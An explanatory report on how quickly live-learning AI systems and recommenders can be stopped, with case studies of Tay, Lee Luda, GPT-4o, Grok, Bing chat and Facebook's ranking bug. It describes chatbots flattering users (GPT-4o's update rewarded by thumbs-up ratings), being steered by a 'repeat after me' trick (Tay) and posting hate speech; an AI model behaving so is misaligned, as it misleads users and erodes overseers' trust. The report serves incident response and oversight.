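# How fast to shut off a system that learns from its users, and who decides

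## What is a live-learning system, and what can be switched off?

A live-learning system is a deployed system whose behaviour changes because of what its users do. In a short-video app, for example, the program that picks the videos adjusts within minutes to what people watch or skip. Some coding assistants and chatbots also learn from their users, usually more slowly. Most software does not learn from its users, and most makers of language models train on a fixed body of data and release a new version every few months.

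When a live-learning system goes wrong, someone has to notice, decide what to do and stop the faulty behaviour. Until they do, the system keeps serving users and often keeps learning from them, so the fault can change or grow. "Shut-off" covers any step taken to stop the behaviour, from slowing the service down to deleting the model.

### The update loop

The system learns in a loop. Users act, for example by clicking, pressing thumbs-up, or keeping or undoing an edit. Software turns each action into a signal, usually a number, which changes the system. Users' reactions to the changed system then start the next round.

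Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, offers a compact example because its developers have published the arithmetic. Its Tab feature suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the signal with a score of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns on average 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which comes to p − 0.25. That is positive only when p exceeds 25%. Training then shifts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, towards whatever scored well, and the model ends up making suggestions only when the programmer has at least a one-in-four chance of wanting them. (The score in actual use is more complicated and also depends on the size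 of the suggestion.)

The method needs reactions to the current version, since reactions to an older one describe a model that no longer exists. Cursor therefore has to ship each new version to users to collect the data for the next. This makes release a step in the training, whereas ordinary software is released after development. A round takes one and a half to two hours. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so a version that served everyone would answer some 25 to 33 million requests before the next one replaced it.

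### Three kinds of learning

The fastest systems change their weights within minutes or hours. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, does this for recommendations. A training machine reads a stream of clicks and likes and sends the changed parameters to the serving machines every few minutes. The Chinese video app Kuaishou runs a similar system for advertising in live streams, with more than 400 million daily users according to *TAGR* (2026). Some language models are now updated this quickly too. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor's coding model, Composer, gets a new version as often as every five hours.

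Other developers collect feedback and retrain on it periodically. The recommender in *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) trains daily on the same day's user interactions. Chatbot makers tend to wait longer. OpenAI did so with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Periodic retraining differs from continuous updating only in degree, but a longer interval gives people time to examine a new version before users get it.

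A system can also learn while its weights stay fixed. It stores what users wrote or how earlier tasks went, then retrieves some of that text and gives it to the model with a new request. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested this on simulated customer service for a bank. After each conversation, the model wrote a short rule into a memory that it could search in later conversations. Its success rate was 1.6 times that of the same model without a memory when it was told only whether it had handled each conversation correctly, and 2.6 times when it was given the correct solution after each failure. Text from users can also cause harm this way. xAI blamed the antisemitic posts its chatbot Grok made in July 2025 on code that left it "susceptible to existing X user posts", as quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

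This report compares live-learning systems with automated systems that do not learn, mainly the routers that send orders to stock exchanges. One such router nearly bankrupted the broker Knight Capital in 2012. Trading has the most developed rules for stopping a machine, and it shows what people can achieve when the system they are stopping does not learn as it runs.

### What learning adds to a software fault

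An ordinary software fault recurs when the same input is repeated. Microsoft's guidance on AI incidents describes the usual routine, in which responders trace the code path, find the defect, patch it, and replay the input that caused the fault to prove that the patch works. Generative AI disrupts this routine even when the model never learns after release, because the same prompt can produce a harmful answer one time and a harmless one the next, and because the cause may lie in a mixture of training data, context and user input.

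People usually recognise a fault by comparing a system's present behaviour with its normal behaviour, but the developers of a live-learning system want its normal behaviour to change. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, found that more than 10% of the embedding parameters in a ByteDance recommender changed within ten minutes. These parameters are the numbers that represent individual users and items, and they make up most of the model. Conditions outside the system change too. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs a model receives, from concept drift, a change in the relation between those inputs and what the model should predict.

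An alarm that reports only "something has shifted" is hard to act on, because the same alert can have causes that need different responses. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose model predicts which customers will leave. An alert fires when page visits by younger users suddenly drop. A marketing campaign may have brought in older shoppers, in which case the engineer should wait. A competitor's sale may have changed what young customers do, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the input, in which case someone must repair the pipeline. If the model also learns live, its own latest update is another possible cause.

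Bad input can also reinforce itself. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term "model feedback loop" when a model's training data depend on decisions that people or machines made using its earlier predictions. For example, if a recommender wrongly stops showing cookery videos, it collects no clicks on them, so its next round of training data contains nothing that would lead it to show them again.

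*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a loop of this sort going wrong. Small language models worked through 30 simulated shopping tasks a day while a second model classified the simulated customers' reactions. Each night, the shopping model trained on the attempts that customers had apparently liked. One version of the second model misclassified polite resignation as approval, and three of the five runs that used it collapsed after the first night's training. Across 97 two-week runs, models trained on a larger share of failed attempts tended to perform worse at the end (rank correlation −0.81). The models were tiny and the customers artificial, so the collapse rate doesn't predict how often a commercial product would fail. But a commercial product could fail in the same way, because this takes only a misread signal and another round of training.

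All this makes it hard to identify the last good version. Feedback effects may become visible only after a system has been in use for some time, so a version that people remember as healthy may already have the fault. The right version may also no longer exist. Monolith sent out new parameters every few minutes but saved a full copy of its training state only once a day, so the newest saved copy could be almost a day old. Liu and colleagues found that gap tolerable for recovering from a broken machine, where any recent copy will do, but undoing a learned fault requires a copy from before the fault appeared, ideally the last one.

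### From throttling to retirement

*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a proposal for incident response at companies with the most capable AI models, lists ways to restrict a model, from blocking individual users to destroying the model. It doesn't include stopping the learning, an option that a live-learning system needs. The list below adds that option and orders the main responses from mildest to harshest.

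| Response | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Throttle: cap the number of requests or users | Part of the volume of harm | The fault, for everyone still served, and the learning |
| Disable one feature, such as a tool or a memory | Harm that passes through that feature | The rest of the service and any learning that does not depend on the feature |
| Freeze: stop the updates | Further learning, good or bad | The current version, with all it has learned |
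| Roll back: restore an earlier version | The current version | The earlier version, and the learning unless someone freezes it too |
| Suspend: take the system offline | All use, and the supply of new signals | Possibly training on data already collected |
| Retire: withdraw it for good | The service, and the model itself if the maker deletes it | Any copies outside the maker's control |

The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises responders to choose reversible measures and to stop ongoing harm first, which favours the milder steps in the upper half of the table whenever one would work. Which mild step works depends on how the system is built. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework* (2026) recommends resetting the memory of a chatbot that has one, quarantining the data source of a system that retrieves documents, and disabling the tools of a system that acts by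 itself. Harsher steps disrupt more people. Suspending a model, for example, can break every product that other firms have built on it. Microsoft did not yet have this problem when it took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours in 2016.

Freezing a system stops it from learning more but does not undo what it has already learned. If someone had frozen one of Kongsilp's collapsed models on the second morning, it would have stayed collapsed. A system can also become less accurate while it is frozen. When Yu and colleagues stopped updating a recommender, its accuracy fell quickly and recovered only when the updates resumed. A freeze makes most sense early, while the damage is small and people need time to think.

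Rolling back to a clean version removes the learned fault from the weights, but not the data that caused it, which are stored separately. Kongsilp's system trained again on its 150 most recent examples every night, so if someone restored the old weights but left those examples in place, the model would relearn the fault the following night. A company that archives its training examples faces the same problem on a larger scale and for longer. This is why the Coalition for Secure AI pairs model rollback with the removal of poisoned data, and asks developers to track which user inputs have entered the training sets, since otherwise they wouldn't know what to remove.

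For a system with fixed weights and a memory, replacing the model may achieve nothing. Tablan and colleagues gave two different models read-only access to each other's memories, which in effect freezes them. Both models did better than they had without a memory, and one gained 22 percentage points. Useful lessons thus survived both the freeze and the change of model, and harmful ones presumably would too, so the memory is what needs to be rolled back.

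### Three latencies

How long a fault lasts depends on three intervals. *Detection latency* runs from the start of the fault until someone or something detects it. *Decision latency* runs from detection to the order to stop. *Stopping latency* runs from the order to the end of the faulty behaviour. A kill switch is a mechanism prepared in advance that stops a system at once. It shortens stopping latency, and also decision latency if an automatic rule triggers it.

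Some companies have begun to set time limits for responding to problems with AI systems. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* calls for a team to be able to carry out at least one containment measure within 60 minutes of declaring an incident. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that when an automatic monitor flags dangerous behaviour by an AI agent at OpenAI, staff must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Both limits apply only after a person or a monitor has noticed a problem, so neither restricts how long detection can take.

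An invented case shows how the intervals add up. A retailer retrains its shopping assistant every night at 02:00 on the past week's conversations. On Monday, pranksters praise the assistant whenever it recommends a product that does not exist. The fault begins at 04:00 on Tuesday, when a version that has learned to do this all the time goes live. An engineer reading complaints recognises the fault at 18:00, so the detection latency is 14 hours. The head of product first wants to rule out a mistake in the complaint figures and orders a rollback at 21:00, which makes the decision latency 3 hours. By 22:00 every customer has Monday's version again, and the stopping latency appears to be 1 hour.

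But the pranksters' conversations are still in the training data. At 02:00 on Wednesday the nightly job trains the restored version on them, and at 04:00 the imaginary products return. The team then freezes the learning, deletes the tainted conversations and rolls back again, finishing at noon, 15 hours after the order to stop the faulty behaviour. The episode lasted 32 hours, and customers were using the faulty version for 26 of them.

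## How long did it take to stop the chatbots that went wrong?

Five chatbots that misbehaved in public between 2016 and 2025 ran for 16 hours to 19 days before their makers stopped or restrained them. Companies rarely publish timestamps as complete as those of the invented retailer, and only OpenAI has published enough dates to separate all three latencies. For the others, some intervals have to come from news reports, and a few remain unknown.

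### Tay

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on March 23, 2016. The chatbot imitated a 19-year-old American, and Microsoft meant it to learn from the people it talked to. Within hours it was posting racist messages and praise for Hitler. According to Quartz's *Microsoft’s AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*, Tay signed off shortly after midnight, about 16 hours after its launch, having posted more than 96,000 tweets.

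Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised that Friday and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people" (TechRadar, *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*). Lee wrote that the company had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not for this one. Microsoft had some reason for confidence because its similar chatbot XiaoIce was already talking to millions of people in China. *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) points out that XiaoIce had learned from users of a heavily censored internet. Its clean history was therefore weak evidence of how a chatbot would fare on Twitter.

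Tay became the standard example of a chatbot that learned bad behaviour from its users, but it is unclear how much of its abuse was learned. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), whose writer had no access to Tay's code, traced what happened through posts on Twitter and the message board 4chan. The first 4chan thread about Tay opened at 11:00. For almost six hours its members baited the chatbot mostly at random, to little effect. At about 16:50 a Twitter user found that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me", and five minutes later someone posted instructions on 4chan. The blogger first assumed that Tay also absorbed the dictated text and reused it with other people, but withdrew the claim after searching for examples and finding none.

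Users did not dictate all of Tay's offensive tweets. When one user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up" without being told to say it. That answer could have come as easily from the text Microsoft used to build Tay as from that day's conversations, and outsiders cannot tell which.

The right way to shut off Tay depended on whether it was only repeating slurs or had learned them. Repeating a slur on request requires no learning, so freezing Tay's learning would not have stopped it, but disabling one command would have. If Tay had also learned the slurs and begun to use them unprompted, disabling the command would have come too late, and Microsoft would have needed to roll Tay back to an earlier version. Suspending the whole chatbot dealt with both possibilities, which is a good reason to suspend first when nobody yet knows the cause.

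Neither source gives a time zone, but if both used the same one, Tay kept posting for about seven hours after the trick became public. We can't tell how much of that time Microsoft spent detecting the abuse and how much it spent deciding what to do. In its first statement, printed in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, Microsoft said it discovered the abuse "within the first 24 hours", which is longer than Tay was online. Once Microsoft decided to stop Tay, doing so probably took little time, since it controlled the account.

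On March 30, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing the chatbot. Tay got stuck in a loop and sent the same message several times a second. The messages reached the feeds of more than 200,000 followers before Microsoft took Tay down again.

### Lee Luda

Scatter Lab, a start-up in Seoul, launched the chatbot Lee Luda on Facebook Messenger on December 23, 2020. *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* (Lee, 2021) reported that Luda, which played a 20-year-old student, attracted more than 750,000 users in three weeks, over 80% of them teenagers. Luda called lesbians "creepy" and train seats reserved for pregnant women "disgusting". Some users drew it into sexual conversations and shared their methods online.

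Scatter Lab first defended Luda by pointing to its keyword filter and saying that the chatbot needed more training and would settle down in time. By January 10 the company also faced a privacy complaint, because it had built Luda from private conversations people had submitted to its other apps. A growing online campaign was demanding Luda's suspension, Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?*. On the afternoon of January 11 the company was still only considering a suspension, and an official told reporters that its statement was late because outside lawyers were reviewing it, Hwang reported in *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"*. The company suspended Luda later that day, 19 days after launch.

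How those 19 days divide between detection and decision depends on what counts as recognising the fault. Buaeri's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended* quotes the company as saying that it had filtered discriminatory expressions whenever it found them during beta testing, before the public launch. So staff knew before launch that Luda could produce hate speech, and they treated the problem as a list of words to block. If that counts as recognising the fault, the detection latency was zero and the decision took all 19 days. A more generous reading counts the decision time from when public complaints made it plain that the filter wasn't working. The decision latency was then a few days, part of which went on legal review.

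Luda may not have been learning live from its users. Daum's *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics* (2021) reports that users' conversations fed its machine learning and that people on forums traded ways to "educate" it. But according to Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* (2021), South Korea's privacy regulator said Luda picked its replies from a database of 100 million messages that women in their twenties had written on KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging app. A user could steer such a chatbot towards an ugly reply by choosing the right words, but the reply would have been in the database since the first day. If so, freezing its learning would have changed nothing, and the fix was to clean or discard the database.

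On January 15, Scatter Lab announced that it would discard both the data and the model once the official investigation was over, according to The Korea Times' *AI developer to discard data used in controversial 'female' chatbot* (2021). But between October 2019 and January 2021, the company had posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub, along with 1,431 real messages that included some users' first names and locations. Anyone who had downloaded the models or messages could keep them.

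The regulator took longer than the company. On April 28, about 100 days after it opened its investigation, it imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for eight violations of the data protection law. Its main finding, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'* (2021), was that Scatter Lab had used some 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 people without removing or encrypting personal details. None of the penalties was for hate speech. More than four years later, in June 2025, a Seoul court awarded damages of up to 400,000 won each to people whose messages the company had used, according to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)*. Scatter Lab appealed.

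The privacy fault took much longer to stop than the hate speech. The regulator dated the use of the messages from February 2020, eleven months before the suspension. Anyone who chatted with Luda could see its insults, but the people whose messages it was built on had no easy way to find out that they had been used.

### GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On May 2, OpenAI published an unusually full account of how the fault arose, why its tests missed it and how long the rollback took.

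OpenAI trains its updates on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, changed how the model used memory, and brought in fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

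Some invented numbers show how harmless steps can add up to harm. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' thumbs ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has the rest, the honest answer's total is 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w and the flattering one's is 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w. The totals are equal when w is 3/7, or about 43%. Raising the weight from 20% to 40% leaves the honest answer ahead, so a developer who tested only that change would see nothing wrong. Raising it further to 45% puts the flattering answer ahead, and training then pushes the model towards flattery.

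Before release, OpenAI tested the update on fixed sets of problems (offline evaluations), and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they focused on what a malicious user could do with the model rather than on whether it agreed too much with ordinary users. The company also gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's (an A/B test), and these users seemed to like it.

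In hindsight, the A/B test had a weakness. It partly measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would do well on such a test because of that flattery.

The only warning came from experienced staff, who talk to each new model before launch to judge how it behaves, a practice OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this version "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody in the hands-on testing explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI's written rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time, but no test in the launch process measured it. The process also did not yet include research on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model.

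OpenAI then had to weigh good numbers against a few testers' unease, and it launched because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call". The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight, because testers often find a new version slightly odd, and a company that held back every update for that reason would release very little. But the numbers here were weak evidence against the testers' doubts, because none of them measured what was bothering the testers.

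The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and OpenAI spent the next two days watching early use and feedback. By Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. OpenAI says it meant this change to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday staff began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

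The detection latency was about three days from when the first users received the model, or two from the end of the rollout. The decision latency was less than a day for the prompt change and perhaps a day for the rollback. The stopping latency of the rollback was about a day, so some users had the faulty model for up to five days. The slowest step was recognising the fault, even though OpenAI was looking for problems. A sycophantic model doesn't crash or return error messages, and many users like the flattery.

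If OpenAI had also counted the testers' unease as detection, the detection latency would have been zero, and the decision would have taken from before the launch until Sunday night. The company's reforms move toward this approach. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers before some releases.

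### Grok

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the fault began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, when an update to the surrounding code gave Grok outdated instructions. Staff noticed bad replies on the morning of July 8. xAI disabled the chatbot after the update had been live for 16 hours, which would have been at about 3 p.m. that day.

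If "morning" means between 6 a.m. and noon, detection took between 7 and 13 hours, much of it overnight. Deciding to stop Grok and then stopping it took the remaining 3 to 9 hours. xAI says it began investigating at once, so Grok must have kept posting in public for at least part of the investigation.

The investigators removed instructions and tested the chatbot to find which ones were responsible. One was to match the "tone, context and language" of the post Grok was answering, and another was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Grok therefore added more hate speech to threads that already contained it. Users' words could change its behaviour within a thread even though the fault was in its instructions, not in the model's weights. xAI deleted the old code, rebuilt the surrounding system and published the new system prompt.

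Grok's fault may have begun before July 7. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, notes that xAI had already changed Grok's public instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Experts Czopek interviewed thought that Grok's instructions and its training on X posts had probably both contributed. If the weekend change was part of the cause, the fault was present for several days before staff recognised it, not just for the 16 hours that the last faulty update was live.

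xAI had also had warnings. In February 2025 users discovered an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI engineer said the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. In May, Grok began to mention "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and taxes. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter it without review. Less than two months later, bad instructions reached Grok again, this time through a code update.

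### Bing's chat limits

Microsoft responded less drastically to its next troubled chatbot than to Tay. On February 7, 2023, it launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, using a language model from OpenAI. Researchers and journalists soon got it to act emotionally, reveal internal information or become confused. On February 17, Microsoft limited each user to 5 turns (one question and one reply each) per conversation and 50 per day, as OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) reported.

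Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long conversations could confuse the model. A chatbot of this kind bases each reply on the conversation so far, so odd material in earlier turns can make later replies odder still. The five-turn limit forced users to start again with an empty conversation. In effect, it was a small automatic shut-off in every chat, and nobody had to recognise a fault first. Most users lost little, since the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

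A throttle is also easy to loosen gradually. Four days after imposing the limits, Microsoft raised them to 6 turns per conversation and 60 per day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*. Microsoft raised the daily limit to 100 on February 24, and on March 8 the limits reached 10 and 120, as Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) reported. Each step let Microsoft check whether the trouble returned before it took the next one, which Tay's suspension did not allow.

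### What the cases have in common

| Chatbot | Detection | Decision | Stopping | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Unknown; all three together took at most 16 hours | Unknown | Probably short | Suspension |
| Lee Luda | From zero to over two weeks, depending on what counts as recognition | From a few days to 19 days | Same day | Suspension, then deletion |
| GPT-4o | About 3 days | Under a day for the prompt change, about a day for the rollback | About 24 hours for the rollback | Prompt change, then rollback |
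| Grok | 7 to 13 hours by xAI's dating | 3 to 9 hours, including the stop | Unknown | Suspension and removal of instructions |
| Bing | Unknown; limits came 10 days after launch | Unknown | Same day | Throttle |

Most of the delay came before the order to stop the chatbot, while people worked out that something was wrong and whether it was serious enough to act on. The exception was GPT-4o, where carrying out the order was slow because OpenAI had to replace a model for a very large number of users without interrupting the service, though a change to the prompt gave quicker partial relief. None of the companies credits an automatic alarm with catching the fault. Complaints or embarrassing screenshots preceded most of the stops.

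In three of the five cases, the maker had also seen a version of the problem in advance. Scatter Lab had filtered hateful phrases before launch, OpenAI's testers had doubts, and xAI had dealt with two earlier episodes of bad instructions. Acting on what they already knew would have helped these companies more than better monitoring after release.

Learning from users played a smaller part in these failures than the chatbots' reputations suggest. Much of Tay's abuse was text that users had told it to repeat, Luda seems to have drawn on a fixed database, and Grok and Bing went wrong within individual threads or conversations. Only GPT-4o's fault clearly came from training on users' feedback, and that training ended before the faulty version was released, so restoring the old version was enough to fix it. Engineers in these five cases did not have to fix a model that was acquiring new faults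 every few hours, as they might with a continuously updated system, so such a system would probably take longer to stop.

Famous cases are also a biased sample, because a failure has to be easy to recognise and quote, and last long enough for outsiders to see it. Faults that engineers fix within minutes rarely reach the newspapers, nor do faults too subtle for anyone to notice. The published timelines also come largely from the companies, which choose when to start counting.

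The distortion can be large. Suppose a company's chatbots develop 100 faults in a year. Staff quietly fix 90 within an hour each. Five are outrageous enough to make the news and last two days each. The last five make the advice slightly worse and go unnoticed for 90 days each. The typical fault lasts an hour at most, but someone who knew only the news stories would conclude that it lasts two days. The five unnoticed faults account for about 97% of the faults' combined duration, and the five in the news for about 2%.

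## Why can a faulty recommender run for months?

A faulty recommender can run for months because it rarely produces anything a user would notice or quote. It shows some kinds of post a little too often, to people who cannot see one another's feeds. Facebook's engineers noticed such a fault in October 2021 and took about five months to fix it, whereas the five chatbots each ran for less than three weeks.

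### How a feed ranks posts

A feed recommender first gathers the posts it could show. On Facebook in 2020, these came only from a user's friends and from the accounts, pages and groups the user followed, as González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*. Models then predict how likely the user is to react to each post. Platforms base these predictions mostly on clicks, likes, comments and shares, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026). The software combines the predictions into a score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top.

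It also lowers the scores of some posts, which is called demotion or downranking. Facebook demotes posts that come close to breaking its rules, and posts that its software has flagged as suspected violations but nobody has reviewed. In 2020 it also demoted repeat offenders. If fact-checkers rated a page's posts false twice within 90 days, or a group's posts three times, fewer people saw what that page or group posted next.

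Demotion can determine which post comes first, as in this invented example. Suppose a post's score is the chance of a like plus five times the chance of a comment. A friend's holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a comment scores 0.30. A false story about a vaccine with a 10% chance of a like and an 8% chance of a comment scores 0.50. Demotion halves the story's score to 0.25, so the photo comes first. If demotion fails, the story comes first, and the app shows no sign of an error.

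The recommender retrains on users' reactions, so the extra comments that the false story collects at the top of the feed may raise the scores of similar stories. A fault in ordinary code can thus spread to the part of the system that learns.

### Facebook's ranking failure

The October 2021 surge happened because Facebook's system failed to demote posts it should have suppressed. *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (The Verge, 2022) drew on a leaked internal report that called the problem a "massive ranking failure". Posts from repeat offenders were getting up to 30% more views worldwide, and the system also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. The engineers could not find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on March 11, 2022.

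A software bug introduced in 2019 caused the problem, but it had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Detection took between 21 and 34 months from the bug's introduction, although there was little to detect for nearly all that time. It was probably quick once the first surge began. The five months that followed were mostly decision latency, when the engineers knew something was wrong but did not know what action to order.

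Restoring the previous version, as OpenAI had done with its sycophantic model, would not have worked here because every version since 2019 contained the bug. Repairs are also hard to test when a fault comes and goes, since two weeks without a flare-up may mean that the repair worked or only that the next one has not started.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, disputed how serious the failure was. Its spokesman Joe Osborne said the company had detected "inconsistencies" on five occasions, which coincided with small, temporary rises in internal metrics. In a statement printed in Protocol's *Facebook boosted harmful posts due to 'massive ranking failure' bug* (2022), Meta said The Verge had "vastly overstated" the bug, arguing that most posts are never eligible for demotion and that its other safeguards had kept working. But the internal report found that the failure had exposed as much as half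 of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks".

Both statements could be true. The faulty code may have handled half of all views, with only a small share of those going to posts it should have demoted. The 30% is also a maximum, and it applies to an unknown number of posts. Carpenter (2022), in *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage*, complained that Osborne gave no data to support the company's reply. Outsiders had little chance of checking the reply because Meta had closed CrowdTangle, the main tool for tracking popular posts, to new users.

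Facebook contained another recommender fault six days after outsiders reported it. The company had promised, once under oath to Congress, to stop recommending political groups. The news site The Markup paid a national panel of users to share data from their feeds, and on January 19, 2021, it reported that Facebook was still recommending such groups. Of the 100 groups the panel saw recommended most often, 12 were political. Facebook began investigating that day, and on January 25 an employee declared the problem "mitigated", according to The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021).

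Facebook kept recommending political groups for mundane reasons. It updated its list of these groups in real time, but some recommendation systems refreshed their copies only every 24 to 48 hours. The software also classified each group by its last seven days of posts, so a group that avoided politics for a week dropped off the list. This turnover in the list accounted for almost 90% of the views of the unwanted recommendations. The repair did not last. In June, The Markup found that just under a third of its 2,315 panellists had received recommendations for political groups since February.

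This fault was easy to recognise because recommending even one political group broke Facebook's promise. The News Feed failure was harder to see because some false posts reach users even when demotion works. Someone had to show that more were getting through than usual.

### Why users do not raise the alarm

Users are unlikely to notice such an increase in their own feeds. Suppose one post in 100 comes from a repeat offender, and someone scrolls past 200 posts a day. After a 30% rise, that person sees 2.6 such posts a day instead of 2. An analyst with data from millions of feeds could detect the change.

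Researchers can also use test accounts to look for faults. In 2019 a Facebook employee created "Carol Smith", a fictional conservative mother who followed mainstream pages such as Fox News. By the second day Facebook was recommending a group linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Amid the Capitol riot, Facebook faced its own insurrection* (2021). A single test account can show that a recommender makes such recommendations, but not how often real people receive them.

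Sometimes no single post is harmful, so a moderator who checked the posts one at a time would approve them all. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* that the European Commission analysed about 20,000 videos in its investigation of TikTok and deliberately focused on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials gave the example of "what I eat in a day" videos. One may do no harm, but they argued that hundreds in a row can damage a vulnerable teenager.

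The company's usage figures may not reveal the problem, and may even improve. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they later say they dislike them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) found that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose more posts hostile to the other political side than a chronological feed did, and that the ranking did not match what users said they wanted.

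*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) tested the effects of showing people fewer or more hostile political posts in their feeds. People who saw fewer rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad while using the feed, and people who saw more rated themselves angrier and sadder by about as much. These effects faded after the experiment. Neither change measurably affected how many times a day people opened the feed, so an engineer who watched only that number would have missed the emotional effects.

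### What replaces the ranking?

Microsoft could take Tay offline without replacing it, but a feed has to show posts in some order, so switching off one ranking means choosing another. The usual fallback is to show posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. An app built around strangers' videos needs a different fallback, such as showing everyone the same list of the country's most popular videos.

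A platform can keep a fallback running at scale. For years, Twitter left a control group of nearly 2 million daily users on a chronological feed, according to *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021). Such a group gives engineers a tested replacement for the ranked feed and a baseline to compare it with. If false posts surge in the ranked feed but not in the chronological one, the ranking is the likely cause.

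Withholding a safety measure from a control group can be dangerous, however. Martin reports that TikTok left about 10% of its users without a change meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. An internal review found that one of those users was a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide.

Experiments suggest that a chronological feed reduces use and has mixed effects on what people see. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. They spent much less time on both platforms and saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, but those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. On X, *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024) found that people on a chronological feed used the site less,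 saw more tweets with news links, and were about as satisfied as people on the ranked feed.

The loss of engagement may vary over time. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed for everyone. Retweets fell by an average of 1.5 per user, but engagement rose in about a third of the months.

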